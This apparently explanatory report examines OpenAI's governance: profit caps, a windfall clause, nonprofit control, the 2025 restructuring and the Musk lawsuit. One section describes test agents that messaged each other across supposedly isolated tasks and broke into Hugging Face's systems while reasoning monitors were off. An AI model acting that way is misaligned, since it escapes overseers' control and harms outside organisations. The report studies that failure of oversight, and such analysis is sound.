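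Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. If a payout of $500 billion were guaranteed, the original cap would have been worth only about $100 billion more than the shares, so his figure depends on the chance of much larger profits. In his earlier essay *The Mask Comes Off*, he argues that most of OpenAI's value lies in that chance, because the company was always a bet on building AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion for the total cap, which is close to Schizer's figure, but says little about how a 20% annual increase would affect the nonprofit's share.

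Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The capped structure paid the nonprofit last, perhaps decades later, whereas the foundation can sell shares or earn dividends much sooner. A charity that wants to prepare society for AI has good reason to prefer less money now to more money later. But the foundation could also have asked for some money now and kept part of its claim on extreme profits. The warrant may do this, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing its size.

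The two sides argued about the price in court. Piedmont Exedra reported the opinion of Schizer, a paid witness for Musk, that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both 2023 and 2025 without properly valuing what it got in return. He based this opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers hoped to prove. A lawyer for Microsoft asked him whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, given that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of the $92 billion target that the return could just as easily have been zero. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so the verdict did not settle whether the price was fair.

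One limit remains in the new arrangement. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and the two companies have capped these payments at $38 billion in total. Once OpenAI reaches this cap, the money it saves benefits all its shareholders, so the foundation benefits only in proportion to its stake.

### The windfall clause

OpenAI wrote its cap into private contracts with its investors. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a commitment that any AI company could make, whatever its ownership. The company promises, long before it has a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate a rising share of them for the benefit of humanity. The commitment binds the company, unlike the personal giving pledges of Anthropic's founders.

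The clause works like an income tax with brackets, but O'Keefe and colleagues set the brackets as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Unlike fixed dollar thresholds, these rise as the world economy grows, so the clause continues to apply only to companies whose profits are large relative to that economy.

Their illustration is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first slice of profit and more on each slice after it:

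| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit and keeps more than $4.5 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues keep every rate below 100% so that a company always gains from earning more. OpenAI's cap was much harsher at high returns, since investors who had reached it got nothing from further success.

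The illustrative rates also stay low even at very high profits. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $100 billion. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in about $46 billion a year. It could double its sales, have no costs and still owe nothing. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, less than 1%. If AI put large numbers of people out of work while profits were spread over several very large companies, these rates would raise little money to help them. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates as a preliminary suggestion, and a real agreement could use higher ones.

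Directors of an ordinary company need a business reason to give away so much of its money. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the windfall clause to stock options and argue that American courts would allow it, because courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

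The argument works only if the expected cost is small when the company signs. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting future money by 10% a year, they calculate an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their stated assumptions seem to give about $980 million, which is still a modest sum for a large technology company.

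It may not survive the progress of AI since then. If a board in 2026 saw a 10% chance of the same payments starting in about 15 years, the cost today would be around $117 billion. Investors would notice an amount that large, and a director of an ordinary company would have trouble calling it routine philanthropy. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to sign the clause. But the clause becomes more relevant and more expensive as advances in AI make extreme profits seem more likely.

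Seger and colleagues describe the clause as a middle way between taxation and letting companies decide what to share. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. They argue for the clause partly because it requires the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority. It could also pay for help in countries that have no AI companies to tax, whereas a tax on an American developer goes to the US Treasury. To avoid charging companies twice, the contract could release them from some of their donations if their taxes and donations together exceeded a reasonable limit.

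A windfall clause may also improve safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI, in which each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Suppose that skipping some tests raises a company's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 billion, and adds $7 billion to its expected losses from an accident. The company will skip the tests, but if every company has promised to give away 40% of the prize, skipping them gains it only $6 billion. That is less than the added losses, so the company does better to run the tests.

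The effect is weaker if companies value the donations almost as much as their own profit, so the model includes a term for how much they mind giving the money away. The effect would also be small at the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, since giving away 1% barely reduces what the winner keeps. And if only one company signs, its rivals have as much reason to hurry as before.

### Moving the profit, and who could collect it

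O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would avoid the clause through loopholes and creative accounting. Under their brackets, if the company with $5 trillion in profit split into two equal companies, each would earn $2.5 trillion, just below the 20% bracket, and owe $22.32 billion. Together they would pay about $45 billion instead of $488 billion.

A windfall clause can cover profit moved to a related company by counting all companies under common ownership as one. Profit moved to a business partner is harder to capture. When an investor such as Amazon also sells the developer compute, a higher price shifts profit from the developer to the investor, and only the developer has signed the clause. OpenAI's cap had a similar gap because it limited only payouts on investment, while Microsoft's agreements also let it profit from selling its own products built on OpenAI's models.

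Reinvestment is even harder to police, because it is often an honest business decision. Research spending counts as a cost, so if the same company spent an extra $2.32 trillion on research, its reported profit would fall to $2.68 trillion and its payment to $24 billion. In return, the owners would have a company with better technology and probably a higher share price. A shareholder benefits from that increase, while a charity with a claim only on yearly profits has to wait. This gives the foundation's 26% stake an advantage over both the old cap and a windfall clause.

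The contract would also need someone able to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to any profits above the cap, but its board also controlled the company that would owe them. When the board agreed to exchange that claim for shares, only the attorneys general of California and Delaware separately represented the public, and they chose not to object.

A windfall trust could fill that role. It would be a separate legal body, named in the contract as the recipient of the money, with trustees whom the developer does not appoint. The trust could inspect the accounts, sue for missing payments and refuse a bad exchange. It could also collect from several developers and spend the money across borders. The founders would still have to decide who chooses the trustees and what they may spend the money on. O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable and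 legitimate in the public's eyes, and also acceptable to the developers, who would otherwise not sign. The last condition is in tension with the others, because developers have an interest in trustees who will not press them too hard.

Even a determined trust would need a court that could collect hundreds of billions of dollars a year from a company that might by then be the richest in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause alone could deal with a company that refused to pay.

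## How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

The profit cap gave OpenAI's nonprofit a claim on money it might never receive, but its control of the company took effect immediately. A nonprofit controls a business when it can appoint and remove the directors, whatever share of the business's value it owns. It can get this power by owning most of the ordinary shares, holding special voting shares, or acting as the managing partner in a partnership. Starting in 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through its own company, and since October 2025 it has held special voting shares.

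A charity's board must use this power for the charity's mission, but members of the public generally cannot sue if it does not. In Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### The charity and its Charter

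OpenAI began in December 2015 as a corporation with no shares, so nobody could buy it. Its certificate of incorporation, which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, irrevocably dedicates its property to its charitable purpose and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. If OpenAI closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government. Under the original bylaws, the directors elected one another each year and could remove a colleague without giving a reason, while donors, staff and the public had no vote.

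The certificate set up OpenAI to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. In 2018 the OpenAI Charter set a more specific mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same result.

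In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

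This leaves the important judgements to OpenAI, including whether a rival shares its values. The promise also works better when one company is clearly ahead than when several are close together. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Not For Private Gain, 2026). If a rival is equally optimistic, each can believe it is ahead, and the promise then never requires OpenAI to stop.

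OpenAI may no longer intend to keep its Charter's promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website that September.

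### A business under the nonprofit's board

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit business in 2019, it kept the nonprofit's board in charge. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). Employees and investors held their financial interests through a separate holding company, and Microsoft later had a minority interest of its own. None of these interests included the right to vote for the nonprofit's board.

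OpenAI said in 2019 that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, even if this cost them their whole stake. It said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, and to pay investors nothing, if that would avoid a dangerous race. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts or any other decision in which the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Three of the eight directors that March worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

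On paper, the board could have withdrawn a profitable product to serve the mission, and investors would have had few grounds to object. In November 2023, it used one of its strongest powers when it dismissed the chief executive.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By then the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

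On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman would step down as chief executive and leave the board. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its work. The announcement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

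Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who remained after his dismissal, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that commercial interests defeated the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its mission.

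The board reversed Altman's dismissal even though no court had overturned it and no investor had a vote on it. It did so because it legally controlled the company but not the people and machines that made the company valuable. Employees could resign, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back, since their stakes would be worth little if OpenAI fell apart. Microsoft could hire them because it had the compute and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

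The directors could in principle have let the company collapse. The Charter does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself, so the mission could have survived without the company. But the same researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. The board would then have lost its influence over AGI and gained little safety.

A nonprofit's legal control may be stronger in other disputes. The board asked employees to put their jobs and savings at risk for a reason it hardly explained. Directors who could show that a particular model was about to cause serious harm might keep far more of the staff on their side. Delaying one model by a month would also give employees less reason to quit than firing a popular chief executive. The episode suggests that, besides votes, a board needs a reason it can make public, some support among the staff, and a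 supplier of compute that will not help everyone leave.

The nonprofit kept its legal rights through the crisis, although most of its directors left the board. When OpenAI later tried to end those rights, it had to deal with two attorneys general.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares and hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

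OpenAI (2024) said the main reason was that it needed investors' money, which was also the main reason it gave for dropping the profit cap. The nonprofit had raised about $137 million in cash donations in its early years. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, and by 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions. OpenAI also argued that the existing arrangement kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company.

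Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of OpenAI in exchange for money. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of the company at its most recent valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion it was then discussing with investors. The nonprofit would have become one of the richest charities in the world.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded charity on the side would give the business an excuse to become a "normal company". He thought the company had to make decisions about prices and safety measures with the mission in mind, because those decisions affect the mission directly.

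*An Open Letter*, published by Not For Private Gain in April 2025, turned this worry into a legal argument. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI or making grants. Controlling how AGI is developed serves that purpose directly, so the letter argues that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries. If the argument is right, a fair price for the shares would not have been enough, because spending the money on hospitals and schools could not make up for losing the power to stop a dangerous model.

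OpenAI's best answer is that control of a company that cannot raise money may soon be worth little. A nonprofit that governs the fifth-best AI developer has little influence over how AGI turns out. This is a serious point, but it is a better argument for giving investors ordinary shares, and perhaps ordinary returns, than for giving them the nonprofit's votes, since investors have often bought shares in technology companies whose founders keep control.

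Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the conversion first came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general.

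The two officials had leverage that the board had lacked in 2023. Employees and investors could not make the officials' authority worthless by moving to another company, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring and the investment that depended on it.

Not For Private Gain pointed out in a second letter that the revised plan still gave the mission less priority than before. The old company had to put the mission first, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance it against shareholders' interests. The final agreements partly restored the mission's priority.

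### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. The table, based largely on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows how the Foundation's position changed.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the company's leaders | Nonprofit's board controls the company | Shareholders choose the directors | Foundation appoints the directors |
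| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Balanced against profit | Ahead of profit in safety and security decisions, balanced elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's power to stop a release | Yes | No | Yes, through a committee |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Small capped stake and all profit above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion | Shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant |

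The terms are in two similar documents, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a statement from Delaware. In return, both attorneys general agreed not to object.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. As long as it keeps these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time.

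Ordinary shareholders can remove directors too, though with difficulty. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining votes, or about 78% if new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director they removed.

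Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive may have become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, found that dismissal used to require a simple majority of the nonprofit's board but now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. With six such directors, as in October 2025, the new rule requires four votes, the same as a simple majority. With eight, it would require six votes instead of five. If the company's board refused to dismiss the chief executive, the Foundation could replace its members, but that is a more drastic step than a single vote.

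**Changes that need approval.** The company must have the Foundation's written consent before it can:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, apart from certain issues of Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

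These rights protect the Foundation from the company but not from the Foundation's own board, which may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice requirement does not let the attorney general veto any of these, but it allows three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

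A stock market listing would be an obvious time to revise these rights. Not For Private Gain reported no known changes to them as of September 2026, but asked OpenAI to confirm that they would remain in place after the listing it was reportedly planning.

OpenAI's directors normally balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on safety and security the company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion but might help someone make a biological weapon. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $10 billion against the danger, but an OpenAI director must ignore the money.

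However, the rule excludes only a reason, and a determined director can often find another reason for the same decision. The director might argue that releasing the model serves the mission because people will use it to cure diseases, or because the revenue will keep OpenAI ahead of more reckless rivals. A court would struggle to tell whether such an argument was sincere. The mission gives little guidance because it is now a single sentence. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that OpenAI removed the rest of its official statement in 2024, including the mention of safety. The attorneys general partly made up for this by requiring the company to publish the Charter, which commits OpenAI to long-term safety, as the principles it will follow. But the Charter is not in the company's certificate, which makes its promises harder to enforce.

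What counts as "safety and security" also matters. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with the public's. If OpenAI opposed a safety law because it would be expensive to follow, its directors could call this an ordinary business decision.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees safety practices in the development and release of models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A separate contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

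The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The documents mention halting releases, but not halting a model's training or its use inside the company, though the committee's general authority over development may cover these. A board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI has not published, sets out the committee's full powers.

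At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap does prevent quarrels between the two boards, but separate boards are useful because one can disagree with the other, and most of the people who would have to remove a failing company director are company directors themselves.

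If these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft but do little for the public. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. Such votes can be used to block a takeover or to protect the public. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, which may remind them of their conflict of interest without removing it.

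The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain observes that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. The old structure gave the nonprofit authority over AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. The Foundation no longer has that authority, so its influence over AGI depends on the committee and on its choice of directors.

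Even so, the agreements let the attorneys general hold OpenAI to specific commitments, on top of the general duties of a charity's directors that they could already enforce. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter.

### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general were negotiating, Elon Musk was trying to enforce the charity's purpose through a private lawsuit. Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, a year after founding a competitor, xAI.

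Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone accepts property given for a particular charitable purpose and takes on a duty to use it that way. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had accepted his money for a nonprofit and then used it to build a business. His lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust.

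In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo the company's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman off the board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

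Altman and Brockman, however, testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla. Musk's lawyers had a private journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

The jury never had to decide whom to believe about this. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if that period began before August 2021. OpenAI said it did, because Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and the for-profit business opened in 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide whether the claim was on time and left the question to the jury.

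On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His damages expert had been testifying before the judge on remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted with the news. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached one. Musk was far from certain to win on the first question. If he gave the money without binding conditions, it became part of the charity's general assets, and the attorney general, rather than a donor, would normally enforce the charity's purpose. The second question matters more to the public because it concerns how far a charity may go in turning its work into a business for private investors.

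Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). Public reports up to early December 2026 do not show a ruling. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle to win, because when the time limit began was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow question about timing. Even if Musk won, the result would probably be another trial rather than a ruling on whether OpenAI broke its promises.

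Murray and Andhov also see the case as a warning against relying on private individuals to police a nonprofit. Musk could afford a long lawsuit, but he also owned a competitor and had waited years to sue. The attorneys general do not have his conflict of interest, and their agreements with OpenAI still allow them to act. California's attorney general agreed not to object provided that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete, and expressly reserved the state's rights.

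## What the OpenAI Foundation has done with its powers and money

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had obtained from OpenAI would ensure that it put safety first and used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Safety now depends partly on how well the OpenAI Foundation oversees the company, and fulfilling the charitable purpose depends partly on how the foundation spends its money.

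The fullest review of the first year comes from Not For Private Gain, which criticizes the restructuring as a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it checked 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It judged that OpenAI was keeping five, and presumed the same of eight more because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", and the other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. It did not say that OpenAI had definitely broken any commitment, but outsiders could confirm compliance with only a few.

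### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

These delays are better evidence of control than a contract clause, because a delay can cost the company sales. They also suggest that staff and investors who rejected Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 may accept a postponed launch. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. A few extra days to finish a test would be routine at any careful company. A long delay to a model that OpenAI badly wanted to sell would be much harder to impose, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever done so.

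The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the hires it announced handle grants and general operations. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract that sets out this support is not public.

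The committee has no staff of its own, so it probably learns about a model mainly from the people who built and tested it. The company can also reorganise those people's teams. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups.

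Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer does not prove that he overlooks the Foundation's duty to supervise. Not For Private Gain still sees a worrying gap between that description and what OpenAI promised the attorneys general.

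### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, shows several earlier points at which the company could have stopped:

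- In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant.
- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed testing on July 7.
- On July 16, Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. OpenAI had not noticed that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on July 21.

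OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

None of these decisions was about releasing a model to customers. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the agents harmed another company before a release was up for decision. The committee also has general authority over safety in development, which it can use only if it knows what is happening. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told the committee about the earlier warnings. If OpenAI did not, the committee needs staff and a right to prompt reports. If OpenAI did, and the committee let the tests continue, better information would not have helped, and the Foundation should ask whether the right people are on the committee.

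California law does not fill this gap. The state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the safety framework the company published in May 2026 to comply with state and European rules, but that framework mostly covers models used outside the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use, but the company can change it.

OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee the investigation. It paused some training and testing until the work met stricter security rules, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework. The existing version, from April 2025, did not set out safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, its highest danger category. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach this level in cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards.

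OpenAI released Astra that week, so the committee presumably approved it about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report.

More changes followed in November. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a new system, Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company said that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their work could give the committee the independent information it has lacked, if it sees the full results and can ask for further tests.

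Governments have taken up the matter themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics on the first anniversary of the agreements, notes that California's attorney general opened an investigation and that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

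The break-in shows that a strong power over releases is poor protection against accidents during development. It does not show that nonprofit control makes a developer less safe, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious, however.

### Who sits on the two boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to add a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In July it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, so neither met this requirement. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers.

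On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

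In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the committee took the problem. But he said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

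The appointment met the requirement, and the Foundation says people who challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards and can outvote the other two. Christiano's expertise may matter more on the smaller committee, where a well-informed objection is harder to ignore.

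Many directors also have business interests that depend on OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. A director with such ties may still judge a model's safety honestly, but the company's board decides for itself which outside interests compromise a director's independence, and it has not explained how it decides.

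### The missing report and the stock market listing

The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

Not For Private Gain wants the report to define "safety and security", because the committee's approval right applies only to such decisions. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and how OpenAI would carry out its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI. Ebrahim, a scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), expects it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission mentions it. A detailed yearly report would at least give the attorneys general information to check.

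The report would also be a good place to explain what happens to the Foundation's rights if OpenAI lists its shares. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for a listing, and that OpenAI's finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because the Foundation's own board would have to give up that power. The committee's approval right is in a separate, unpublished contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a listing would affect it.

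The Foundation's financial stake shrinks if OpenAI issues new stock, which has probably happened already. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the earlier owners kept 730/852 of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. If a listing then added new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation would own about 20%. It would still choose every director, but the other shareholders could remove one with about 83% of their votes, instead of 90%.

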